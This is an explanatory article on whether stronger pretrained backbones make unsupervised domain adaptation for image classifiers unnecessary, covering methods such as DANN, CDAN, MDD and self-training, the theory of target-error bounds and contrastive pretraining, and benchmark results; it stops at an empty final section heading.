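# Does stronger pretraining make unsupervised domain adaptation unnecessary?

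## What is unsupervised domain adaptation, and what is it compared with?

Unsupervised domain adaptation is a family of methods for training an image classifier to work on a kind of picture that nobody has labelled. A typical case is a classifier trained on photographs and then used on clip art. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) tested this case without adaptation. They trained ResNet-50, long the field's standard neural network, on labelled photographs of 345 kinds of object. It classified 81.9% of new photographs correctly, but only 44.9% of clip-art pictures of the same kinds of object.

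The photographs are the source, which has labelled training images. The clip art is the target, where the classifier has to work but labels are missing. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) states the task formally. The training algorithm receives labelled pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from the source and only images $x_i$ from the target, and must return a classifier $\eta$ with a low target risk, $\Pr(\eta(x) \neq y)$ on target images. "Unsupervised" therefore refers only to the target. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (Chaddad, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this task from supervised adaptation, which has labels for all the target images, and semi-supervised adaptation, which has labels for some of them. Domain generalisation is stricter than any of these, since no target images are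 available during training.

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a small layer on top turns the features into a probability for each class. Engineers usually pretrain the backbone on a large general collection of images instead of starting from random weights, then fine-tune it on the labelled images of the task. Fine-tuning on the source images alone is called source-only training, and it is the baseline that adaptation must beat. If adaptation leaves target accuracy below this baseline, the result is called negative transfer.

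The upper reference point is the oracle, a model trained with target labels, although an adapted model can outperform it. In *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2017) adapted a digit classifier from synthetic images to photographed house numbers and reached an error of 2.9%, compared with 3.4% from training on the labelled house numbers.

The source-only baseline varies between papers, even with the same backbone and the same shift. For the step from photographs to clip art in a smaller test set, Office-Home, *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) lists 41.2% for source-only training with ResNet-50 and 51.8% for the adaptation method DANN. *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 49.0% for source-only training. Against that baseline, DANN's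 gain shrinks from 10.6 points to 2.8, although DANN might also have scored higher under the second recipe. Kalluri and colleagues found the same problem in the published code of several methods. With every adaptation loss switched off, the programs should have produced the same source-only accuracy, but their results differed. One used a deeper classification layer, another evaluated ten crops of each test image, and a third distorted the source images more heavily during training. A reported gain means little unless both sides of the comparison share such choices.

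### Three kinds of shift

Photographs and clip art show the same objects in different styles. A second kind of shift comes from differences in place or equipment. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test sets drawn from practical applications, describes camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. The lighting, colours, camera angle, background and vegetation change from one camera to the next. In its hospital example, tissue slides look different partly because laboratories stain them differently.

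Class frequencies can also shift. A camera by a river may record mostly deer and one on a ridge mostly goats, even if each deer looks the same in both places. Researchers often call this label shift, and use covariate shift to mean a change in the images that doesn't change the relation between image and label. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) resampled one test set to produce each shift separately, but in practice they tend to occur together. Koh and colleagues list relative animal frequencies among the things that vary between cameras.

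The distinction matters because many adaptation methods make source and target features look alike as a whole. Suppose 60% of the source animals are deer but only 20% of the target animals are. A perfect match between the two sets of features would then have to place many target animals of other species among the source deer.

### How adaptation uses the unlabelled images

The best-known family is adversarial alignment, and its standard example is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, of Ganin and colleagues. DANN is based on a bound from learning theory. Target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between source and target features, and the error of the best single classifier for both settings, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. Training can use source labels to reduce the source error and unlabelled target images to reduce the distance. The error of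 the best single classifier can't be determined from the data, because it depends on the target labels.

To estimate the distance, DANN adds a domain classifier, a second small network that receives the features and predicts whether the image came from the source or the target. Let $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ be the weights of the backbone, the label classifier and the domain classifier, $L_y$ the loss on class labels and $L_d$ the loss on the source-or-target question. Write $\bar{L}_y$ for the average label loss on the source images, and $\bar{L}_{\text{source}}$ and $\bar{L}_{\text{target}}$ for the average of $L_d$ on the source images and on the target images. The objective is

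$$E=\bar{L}_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\,\big[\bar{L}_{\text{source}}(\theta_f,\theta_d)+\bar{L}_{\text{target}}(\theta_f,\theta_d)\big].$$

The goal of training is a saddle point of $E$, where the backbone and label classifier minimise $E$ and the domain classifier maximises it. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of alignment relative to classification.

One training step runs as follows. The backbone computes features for a few labelled photographs and a few unlabelled clip-art pictures. The label classifier predicts classes for the photographs, and the domain classifier predicts the origin of every picture. The algorithm then computes the gradients of both losses and, with learning rate $\mu$, makes three updates:

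$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y-\mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_y},\qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d-\mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_d},\qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right).$$

Training updates the label classifier and the domain classifier to reduce their own losses. It updates the backbone to reduce the label loss but, because of the minus sign before $\lambda$, to increase the domain loss. The backbone therefore learns features that distinguish a chair from a table but not a photograph from a drawing. The only unusual component in the code is a gradient reversal layer, which passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Ganin and Lempitsky had introduced this layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014).

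Progress can be measured by training a classifier to tell source from target. If its error is $\varepsilon$, the estimated distance between them is $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 2 when the classifier separates the two perfectly and 0 when it does no better than chance.

Even when the distance is zero, classes can be mismatched, for instance when clip-art chairs have the same features as photographed tables. Long and colleagues' conditional version, CDAN, addresses this by also giving the domain classifier the predicted class probabilities. It multiplies every feature by every class probability, so the input is the outer product $f \otimes g$ of the feature vector $f$ and the prediction $g$. With 256 features and 65 classes, this product has 16,640 entries. When there are more than 4,096, CDAN uses a smaller random projection instead of the full product. A variant also weights each image by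 $1+e^{-H(g)}$, where $H(g)$ is the entropy of the prediction, so that uncertain images count for less. On the Office-Home shift from photographs to clip art, this variant reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for DANN.

Why it helps is less clear. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that the two objectives coincide if the domain classifier has unlimited capacity and the same function turns features into predictions in both settings. The prediction then adds no information to the features, so the advantage in practice presumably comes from making the comparison easier for a domain classifier of limited size. *IDAL* (2025), a method for natural images, still builds on this design.

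Discrepancy methods measure the distance between source and target through disagreement between classifiers. A recurring example in later comparisons is margin disparity discrepancy (MDD), from *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019). MDD adds an auxiliary classifier that uses the same features as the main one and is trained to agree with it on source images and disagree with it on target images. Where the auxiliary classifier can do both, the source labels do not determine the target predictions. The backbone is trained to shrink the gap between target and source disagreement, again through gradient reversal, so MDD is also adversarial but has no domain classifier. A factor $\gamma$ gives extra weight to agreement on the source and corresponds to a margin of $\log\gamma$ between the winning class and the rest.

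MDD reached 60.2% on the same Office-Home shift. Its theory needs some caution with deep networks. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the simpler discrepancies MDD builds on become meaningless when the set of allowed classifiers is too large, and deep networks allow a great many. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained the auxiliary classifier without training the backbone against it, and the measured discrepancy soon rose to 1.

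Confusion minimisation drops alignment altogether. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum Class Confusion for Versatile Domain Adaptation*, started from the errors of a source-only model that had learned from computer renderings. On real images it took more than a quarter of the cars for trucks. Their method, MCC, works on the predictions for a batch of target images. It first softens the probabilities, because neural networks tend to be overconfident, and gives each image $i$ a weight $w_i$ that is larger when the prediction is more certain. For each pair of classes $j$ and $j'$ it then computes

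$$C_{jj'}=\sum_i w_i\,\hat{y}_{ij}\,\hat{y}_{ij'},$$

where $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ for image $i$. After dividing each row of this table by its sum, MCC adds up the entries off the diagonal and minimises their total together with the ordinary loss on source labels. Leaving the weights aside, an image at 50% car and 50% truck contributes 0.25 to the car–truck entry, and one at 99% and 1% contributes about 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore do little damage to the estimate, though by the same token the loss does little to correct them.

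Self-training uses the classifier's own predictions on target images as labels. Usually, the algorithm gives an image the pseudo-label $\hat{y}=\arg\max_c p^c$ only if the largest class probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, adds these images to the training set, trains again and repeats. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this rule. The threshold matters because, according to the survey *Self-Training* (2022), labelling every image in the first round would produce a classifier that performs just like the previous one. French and colleagues used a softer variant, in which a student network learns to match a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's own. In their small-image tests, they matched the student to the teacher only on images where the teacher was at least 96.8% confident.

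Self-training can reinforce a model's errors because the model learns from its own predictions. When French and colleagues adapted a model from handwritten digits to house numbers, it gradually came to label most images as "1", the most common digit in the target data. Penalizing uneven predictions prevented this, but they expected the penalty to do harm where the true classes are very uneven, as they are in camera-trap images. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* documents a similar bias when only the appearance of the images differed between domains, with four of twelve classes almost disappearing from the pseudo-labels.

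### Where the backbone comes from

All these methods, like source-only training, normally start from a pretrained backbone, so the comparison is about what adaptation adds to a given pretraining. There are three main forms of pretraining. Supervised pretraining uses images with class labels, most often ImageNet-1K, with 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, or the larger ImageNet-22K, with 14.1 million images. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels because its task comes from the images themselves. For example, the network may learn to fill in a hidden part of a picture or to give similar features to two crops of the same picture. Image-text pretraining uses captioned pictures and trains the model to give each picture features close to those of its caption. The model can then do zero-shot classification, which means it classifies a new image without any training on the task, by comparing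 the image with phrases such as "a photo of a chair" and picking the closest. Web-scale models, pretrained on hundreds of millions of images or more, include CLIP, an image-text model, and the self-supervised DINOv2 and DINOv3. Matched pretraining instead uses images of the same kind as the task, such as scenes for scene recognition. The choice of pretraining matters because, as Kim and colleagues found, strong backbones with source-only training have outperformed older adapted models.

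### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from six test sets. The sizes below are from Long and colleagues for Office-Home and VisDA, Kim and colleagues for DomainNet and CUB, and Koh and colleagues for iWildCam.

| Test set | Content | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 15,500 images, 65 classes of everyday objects | Style: art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| DomainNet | 586,000 images, 345 classes | Style: photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches, quick drawings, infographics |
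| VisDA-2017 | More than 280,000 images, 12 classes | Computer renderings to real images |
| CUB | 200 bird species; about 15,000 images in the version with paintings | Photographs to paintings or drawings |
| iWildCam | 203,029 images, 323 cameras, 182 animal species | Camera location, including species frequencies |
| GeoPlaces | Photographs of places | United States to Asia |

Most of the shifts on the list are changes in style, and a method that does well on clip art may not do well on photographs from a new camera. Kalluri and colleagues found that the accuracy of a source-only ResNet-50 fell from 57.2% to 36.1% on GeoPlaces, even though source and target are both photographs.

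Two scoring details affect how to interpret the results. Koh and colleagues score iWildCam by macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones, while Kim and colleagues report accuracy. On Office-Home and CUB, most earlier studies reported accuracy on the same target images they had adapted to. Kalluri and colleagues instead set aside a tenth of the images for testing.

### Three ways to state a gain

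Let $b$ be the target accuracy of source-only training and $a$ the accuracy after adaptation, both in per cent. The plainest statement of the gain is in points of accuracy, $a-b$. Kalluri and colleagues mostly give it as a percentage of the baseline, $(a-b)/b$. The third measure is the share of error removed, $(a-b)/(100-b)$, which relates the gain to the mistakes that source-only training leaves. Invented figures for a weak and a strong backbone show how far the three can diverge:

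| | Source-only | Adapted | Points | Percentage of baseline | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak backbone | 50% | 60% | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Strong backbone | 85% | 91% | 6 | 7% | 40% |

Adaptation helps the weak backbone more when the gain is measured in accuracy points or as a percentage of the baseline, but it helps the strong backbone twice as much when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. In 10,000 pictures, adaptation prevents 1,000 of the weak backbone's 5,000 mistakes (20%) and 600 of the strong backbone's 1,500 (40%).

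A gain expressed as a percentage of baseline accuracy almost inevitably shrinks as backbones improve, because there is less room for improvement. The largest possible gain is 100% from a baseline of 50% but less than 18% from a baseline of 85%, so a shrinking percentage does not by itself show that adaptation has become less effective. The share of error removed, by contrast, magnifies noise when the baseline is high. From a baseline of 98%, a chance gain of half a point removes a quarter of the error. This measure also treats every remaining mistake as one that adaptation could have prevented, including those caused by wrong labels in the test set.

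## Why would better pretrained features reduce the need for adaptation?

A better backbone reduces the need for adaptation if its features already place photographed and drawn chairs on the same side of a classifier's boundary. The remaining need for adaptation depends on a few quantities. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) combines them in a bound that underlies DANN and many later methods.

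### The bound on target error

Fix a backbone, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, for example all linear classifiers on its features. For a task with two classes and $m$ unlabelled images from each setting, every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda .$$

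Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target images that $h$ gets wrong. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest gap, for any pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. If some pair disagrees on 5% of photographs and 45% of clip-art pictures, the divergence is at least 0.8 and adds at least 40 percentage points to the bound. The hat marks an estimate from the available images, and the square root allows for the error of that estimate. In it, $v$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers are. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier can reach. If the best one gets 3% of photographs and 7% of clip art wrong, $\lambda$ is 0.10.

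To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best single classifier for both settings. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target image, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. Their rate of disagreement on the source is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$, and the target rate exceeds it by at most half the divergence. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling error.

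The bound is more useful for identifying what affects the error than for its numerical value. A linear classifier on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 has $v=2{,}049$. With 10,000 images from each setting and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term alone is about 8, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The term falls to 0.1 only at about 130 million images from each setting. It reflects only how well the divergence can be estimated from the images, so the theorem does not imply that accuracy will keep rising as more are added. The early levelling-off that Kalluri and colleagues observed is therefore consistent with the theorem, although they interpreted it as a contradiction.

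Pretraining can lower each of the other terms. Features that separate chairs from tables keep the source error low even with few labels. Features that respond more to shape than to colour or texture give photographed and drawn chairs similar values, which reduces the divergence. They also allow one boundary to separate chairs from tables in both photographs and drawings, which lowers $\lambda$. The effect on $\lambda$ is probably the hardest for adaptation to replicate, because nothing in DANN's objective controls $\lambda$.

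### How alignment can do harm

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example showing that alignment can even raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Each image is a single number. Source images are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −0.5. Target images are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 1.5. The rule "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes on source or target images, so $\lambda$ is 0 before alignment.

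Now add 1 to every source image and subtract 1 from every target image. Both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But class 1 now occupies the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. Any prediction at a given point is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, so a classifier's source and target error rates always add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target image wrong.

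In this example the classes are equally common in both settings, and a luckier alignment would have matched them correctly. When class frequencies differ, even a classifier that is perfect on the source will make errors on the target after a perfect alignment. Suppose half the source pictures show cats and half show dogs, while the target has 80% cats and 20% dogs. A classifier's predictions depend only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution in both settings, it must predict the same mix of classes in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore predicts 50% cats on the target. Of 100 target pictures, 80 show cats but only 50 are labeled "cat", so at least 30 cats are mislabeled as dogs, an error rate of at least 30%.

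Source-only training has no such limit. If cats and dogs keep the same features and only their frequencies change, a perfect source classifier also labels all 100 target pictures correctly. The overall feature distributions still differ, because more target pictures fall on the cat side of the boundary, and alignment would remove this difference even though it causes no errors. A classifier on aligned features can't avoid the limit by giving up some source accuracy, because its source and target error rates always add up to at least 0.30. For example, if it predicts 80% cats in both domains, it gets at least 30% of the source wrong.

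Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Let $d_Y$ be the distance between the class frequencies of the two settings and $d_Z$ the distance between their features, both measured as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. If $d_Y\ge d_Z$, then

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2 .$$

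For the cats and dogs, $d_Y$ is about 0.27 and perfect alignment makes $d_Z$ zero, so the theorem guarantees only that the combined error is at least about 4%. A lemma used to prove the theorem gives a minimum target error of about 7% when the source error is zero. Both bounds are correct but much weaker than the 30% from counting, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest.

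Real methods align features only partly, which weakens the guarantee. If the best possible domain classifier has error $\varepsilon$ on equal numbers of source and target images, the predicted share of cats can differ between the settings by up to $1-2\varepsilon$. The minimum combined error in the example then becomes $0.30-(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is above zero only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 35%, so harm is certain only when alignment has gone quite far. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) goes further and calls methods that learn invariant features "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ. But better alignment is only guaranteed to raise the minimum error, and the actual error may already have been higher.

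Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four shifts between digit datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose steeply for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training images kept increasing. The theory predicts such a decline, but mismatched classes could also have caused it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested practical applications and likewise found that alignment performed worse than source-only training on several shifts between places.

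Equal class frequencies would solve only part of the problem. *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Representation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) proves that low source error and a small divergence between the domains make target features resemble source features, but do not ensure that the target classes are separate. Ensuring this requires a further constraint on the target images. Minimum class confusion and self-training both add something like this constraint, and pretraining may provide it before adaptation begins.

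### How features can transfer without alignment

A small divergence is only one way to guarantee a low target error, though the bound makes it look necessary. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studied features that transfer well even though source and target remain easy to tell apart. The features came from contrastive pretraining on unlabelled images from both settings, followed by ordinary training on the source labels.

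Contrastive pretraining makes two altered copies of an image, called augmentations, and trains the backbone to give them similar features while keeping the features of random images apart. The alterations can be drastic. A crop may keep only 8% of the picture, and a colour change may remove the colour altogether. A small grey patch of a photographed clock can look much like a patch of a sketched clock, and training then draws the two kinds of picture closer together. Shen and colleagues describe such links by the probability that two pictures arise as augmentations of the same original:

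- $\rho$: same class and same setting
- $\alpha$: same class, different settings
- $\beta$: different classes, same setting
- $\gamma$: different classes and different settings

The condition is that $\rho$ exceeds both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both exceed $\gamma$. For example, an augmented clock photograph should resemble a clock sketch or a butterfly photograph more than a butterfly sketch.

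A case with four pictures shows why this is enough. Up to scaling, there are three ways to divide the pictures into two equal groups, and each could become a feature:

| | Setting | Class | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Butterfly sketch | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clock photograph | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Butterfly photograph | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The class feature and the mixed feature have identical values on the labelled sketches that make up the source, so the labels can't determine which one the classifier should use. On photographs, the class feature is always right and the mixed feature is always wrong. How well the classifier works on photographs therefore depends on which feature pretraining has kept.

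In the mathematical version of contrastive learning that Shen and colleagues analyse, the backbone keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues of the table of link probabilities. The eigenvalues are $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ for the setting feature, $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ for the class feature and $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ for the mixed feature. The class feature's eigenvalue is therefore larger than the mixed feature's by $2(\alpha-\gamma)$, and the setting feature's is larger by $2(\beta-\gamma)$. The backbone has room for three features, one of which is the same for every picture and so carries no information. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both exceed $\gamma$, it drops the mixed feature, and a classifier trained on sketches gets every photograph right. If instead $\alpha<\gamma<\beta$, it drops the class feature, and a classifier trained the same way gets every photograph wrong.

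Shen and colleagues extend this to any number of classes, with links drawn at random at the four rates. The target error of a linear classifier shrinks as the number of images per class grows, and it shrinks faster the further $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie above $\gamma$. They also prove that another linear classifier can separate source from target almost perfectly using the same features. This is possible because the features encode domain and class along different directions, so a classifier for one can ignore the other.

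They trained all models without ImageNet pretraining so that every method used the same images. The contrastive method was SwAV, and the comparison included SENTRY, a self-training method. They used a version of DomainNet with 40 classes and four styles. In Living-17 and Entity-30, both made from ImageNet, the source and target contain different subtypes of each class, such as different breeds of dog. The figures are target accuracy in per cent, using the better of two augmentation settings for the first three methods.

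| | Source labels only | DANN | SENTRY | SwAV | SwAV with extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, mean of 12 shifts | 37.7 | 45.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 | 51.7 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| Entity-30 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 65.9 |

Contrastive pretraining roughly matched the better of the two adaptation methods on DomainNet and Living-17, and beat both on Entity-30. Augmentation explains part of this result. DANN reached 38.4% on DomainNet with its usual augmentations and over seven points more with SwAV's.

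The features also behaved as the theory predicts. On DomainNet, a classifier could tell the source and target versions of a class apart with 8% error in SwAV's features and 14% in DANN's. By the formula $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, half the distance is about 0.84 for SwAV and 0.72 for DANN. If these figures are used as the divergence, the upper bound on target error is above 84% for SwAV and above 72% for DANN, although their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. By the same measure, DANN was far from the 35% at which harm became certain for the cats and dogs.

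To estimate these links, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish augmented images from two groups, such as clock photographs and butterfly sketches, and used the error as a measure of connection. On DomainNet the errors were 27.4% for $\alpha$, 32.9% for $\beta$ and 25.1% for $\gamma$, which narrowly satisfies the condition. A formula using only the ratios $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$ explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's accuracy gains across the 12 shifts, but an average of 21% for the other methods. The fit has two free parameters and twelve data points, so it is suggestive at best. A more direct test on Living-17 removed the images that connect source and target, keeping only those that a domain classifier placed most confidently. Pretraining on the remaining images gave target accuracy 4 to 16 points lower than pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

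Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the random links are an artificial assumption. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses neither the random links nor the condition on $\beta$. Its proof requires links between pictures in different settings to be stronger when the pictures share a class than when they don't, and a factor of 8 is large enough. Each class in each setting must also form a well-connected cluster with few links to the others. The classifier is a modified linear one, built from the average features of each class. The source and target clusters can lie far apart in the features, as long as their relative positions match.

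### When pretraining is itself a use of target data

Both proofs assume that the unlabelled pretraining images include some from the target domain. Shen and colleagues' procedure therefore uses the same data as DANN and counts as unsupervised domain adaptation, even though it has no alignment loss. Its success can't show that unlabelled target images are unnecessary, because that would require a backbone pretrained without them.

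In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) trained networks from random weights on eight collections and averaged the target accuracy. Source labels alone gave 48.9%, self-training 57.0%, contrastive pretraining on source and target images 62.4%, and contrastive pretraining followed by self-training 67.6%. When they removed the target images from the contrastive stage but kept them for self-training, the average fell to about the level of contrastive pretraining alone, so accuracy was highest when both stages used the target images. Without a shift between labelled and unlabelled images, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining gained less than one point.

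To explain this, Garg and colleagues analyse a model with two kinds of feature. An invariant feature indicates the class in both the source and the target, while a spurious one, such as a background, indicates it only in the source. Contrastive pretraining strengthens the invariant feature relative to the spurious one but doesn't eliminate the spurious one, and a classifier trained on source labels still relies on both. But its predictions on the target are accurate enough to start self-training. Repeated training on these pseudo-labels then reduces the classifier's weight on the spurious feature, because that feature is only noise in the target.

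On the real datasets too, contrastive pretraining mainly raised the accuracy that a linear classifier could reach with target labels, while self-training mainly brought the source-trained classifier closer to that accuracy. In terms of the bound, pretraining lowers $\lambda$ by making a good joint classifier possible, and adaptation helps to find that classifier. A strong backbone could therefore reduce the need for adaptation without necessarily removing it. Garg and colleagues assume equal class frequencies, so their analysis doesn't cover the case where alignment is most dangerous.

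A single pretraining run can serve several targets. The last column of Shen and colleagues' results comes from one run on the unlabelled images of several related settings. That run was used for every shift among them and added nearly seven points on DomainNet. Web-scale pretraining may work similarly if its images include clip art, sketches and paintings, but then part of the gain comes from unlabelled images like those of the target.

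### What the theory leaves undecided

Connectivity has had one revealing test outside the usual style shifts. Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, compared contrastive pretraining with training from scratch on the tumour slides and camera traps of WILDS. Pretraining raised accuracy on slides from a new hospital from 65.2% to 91.4%, but the macro F1 score on new cameras only from 30.4 to 31.2. They then estimated the links:

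| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| Camera traps | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |

The slides satisfy Shen and colleagues' condition, but the camera traps violate it because their $\beta$ is below $\gamma$. Qu and Xie think this explains the difference. However, the violation is small, and HaoChen and colleagues showed that the condition is unnecessary. The ratio their proof does need, $\alpha/\gamma$, is better for the camera traps (1.5) than for the slides (1.05), though both are far below 8. A simpler possible reason is that WILDS, according to Sagawa and colleagues, has unlabelled slides from the target hospital but no unlabelled images from the target cameras.

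Qu and Xie's remedy is to design augmentations for the known shift, such as pasting an animal onto backgrounds from other cameras that have recorded the same species. They apply these augmentations while training on the source labels, after ordinary contrastive pretraining. In a small constructed example, pretraining and targeted augmentation each fail alone but reach zero target error together. Knowing how the domains differ can therefore make up for links that generic crops and colour changes do not provide.

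More recent theory is closer to the case of pretraining without target images, but doesn't show what adaptation would add. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) derives limits on accuracy from the distance between a class's average features in pretraining and in later use. In its experiments, accuracy fell as this distance grew, on artificially corrupted images and on shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The relation also held when the pretraining data was unknown and clustering was used as a substitute. This helps explain why one backbone needs more help than another on a given target, but doesn't show whether adaptation can provide that help. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) applies connectivity to domain generalisation and acknowledges that its assumptions can't all hold for real data.

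*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) argues that existing adaptation theory is insufficient for pretrained models. It treats photographs and clip art as two copies of the same complicated shape in feature space, differing only by a rotation and a displacement. Pretraining learns the shape, and a small added component, the adapter, has to learn only the rotation and displacement. If more pretraining data leaves a simpler adapter to learn, the error provably falls faster with each additional target example. However, the theorem assumes that the target examples are labelled, and it covers predicting a number rather than a class. It leaves open whether unlabelled images are enough to find the right rotation and displacement, which is the question that matters for unsupervised adaptation.

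These results can't be used to predict how many points adaptation will add to a given backbone. A recent experiment suggests that the gain depends heavily on whether the features are pretrained. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) combines contrastive learning with adversarial alignment, and its method had its clearest advantage when the features were learned from scratch. With pretrained weights, it performed worse on single-source shifts than a comparison model based on ViT-B, a widely used transformer backbone.

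## How much does adaptation add when the backbone is stronger?

Adaptation still improves strong backbones pretrained on labelled ImageNet images when the domains differ in style, but usually by fewer points than it improves ResNet-50. Strong backbones make fewer mistakes before adaptation. The share of those mistakes that adaptation removes is lower than with weaker backbones in some experiments and about the same in others.

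### Strong backbones without adaptation

In 2022, Kim and colleagues measured how well newer backbones perform with source-only training. They gave each publicly available pretrained network a new final layer, fine-tuned the network on photographs alone and tested it on images in other styles. For most backbones, they chose the optimiser and learning rate using a held-out fifth of the source images.

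Some of the backbones were convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The others were transformers, such as ViT, DeiT and Swin, which divide the image into patches and learn which patches to combine. The table shows average target accuracy (%) after training on photographs.

| Backbone | Weights | Pretraining | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet |
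|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23 million | ImageNet-1K | 64.1 | 42.3 | 30.2 |
| Swin-S | 48 million | ImageNet-1K | 70.8 | 56.5 | 36.0 |
| Swin-B | 86 million | ImageNet-1K | 71.7 | 57.1 | 36.6 |
| Swin-B | 86 million | ImageNet-22K | 80.7 | 70.3 | 42.3 |
| Swin-L | 194 million | ImageNet-22K | 82.9 | 73.0 | 45.1 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 million | ImageNet-22K | 83.5 | 71.9 | 45.3 |

A "stronger backbone" can differ from ResNet-50 in architecture, size and pretraining images, and these contribute unequally. Swin-T, which has about as many weights as ResNet-50 and the same pretraining images, was 3 points better on Office-Home. On the bird paintings of CUB, Swin-T was 10 points better than ResNet-50 and DeiT-S 16 points better, but ConvNeXt-T was barely better. Kim and colleagues chose the training settings for the small backbones on CUB by target accuracy, because source accuracy was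 a poor guide. This probably overstates the small backbones' accuracy, so the real gap on birds may be wider than the table shows.

The effect of model size also varied. Replacing the smallest ViT with one that had 14 times as many weights raised accuracy on Office-Home from 70.2% to 82.3%, but more than doubling the size of Swin-B added only 2 points. Pretraining Swin-B on the larger dataset added 9 points with no change to its architecture.

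ConvNeXt-XL reached 83.5% on Office-Home without any target images. The best adapted ResNet-50 in the same comparison, trained with a clustering method called SRDC, reached 72.8%. The gap was wider on DomainNet, at 45.3% against 27.9% for the best ResNet-101 adapted from photographs. But that comparison is weak, because a ResNet-101 trained only on source images reached 33.0% in the same table, higher than any of the adapted ones. A ResNet-101 adapted from five labelled styles instead of one is a fairer comparison, and it reached 44.8%.

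These results favour replacing an old backbone over adapting it, but they don't show whether the new backbone would also benefit from adaptation.

### Adding adaptation to strong backbones

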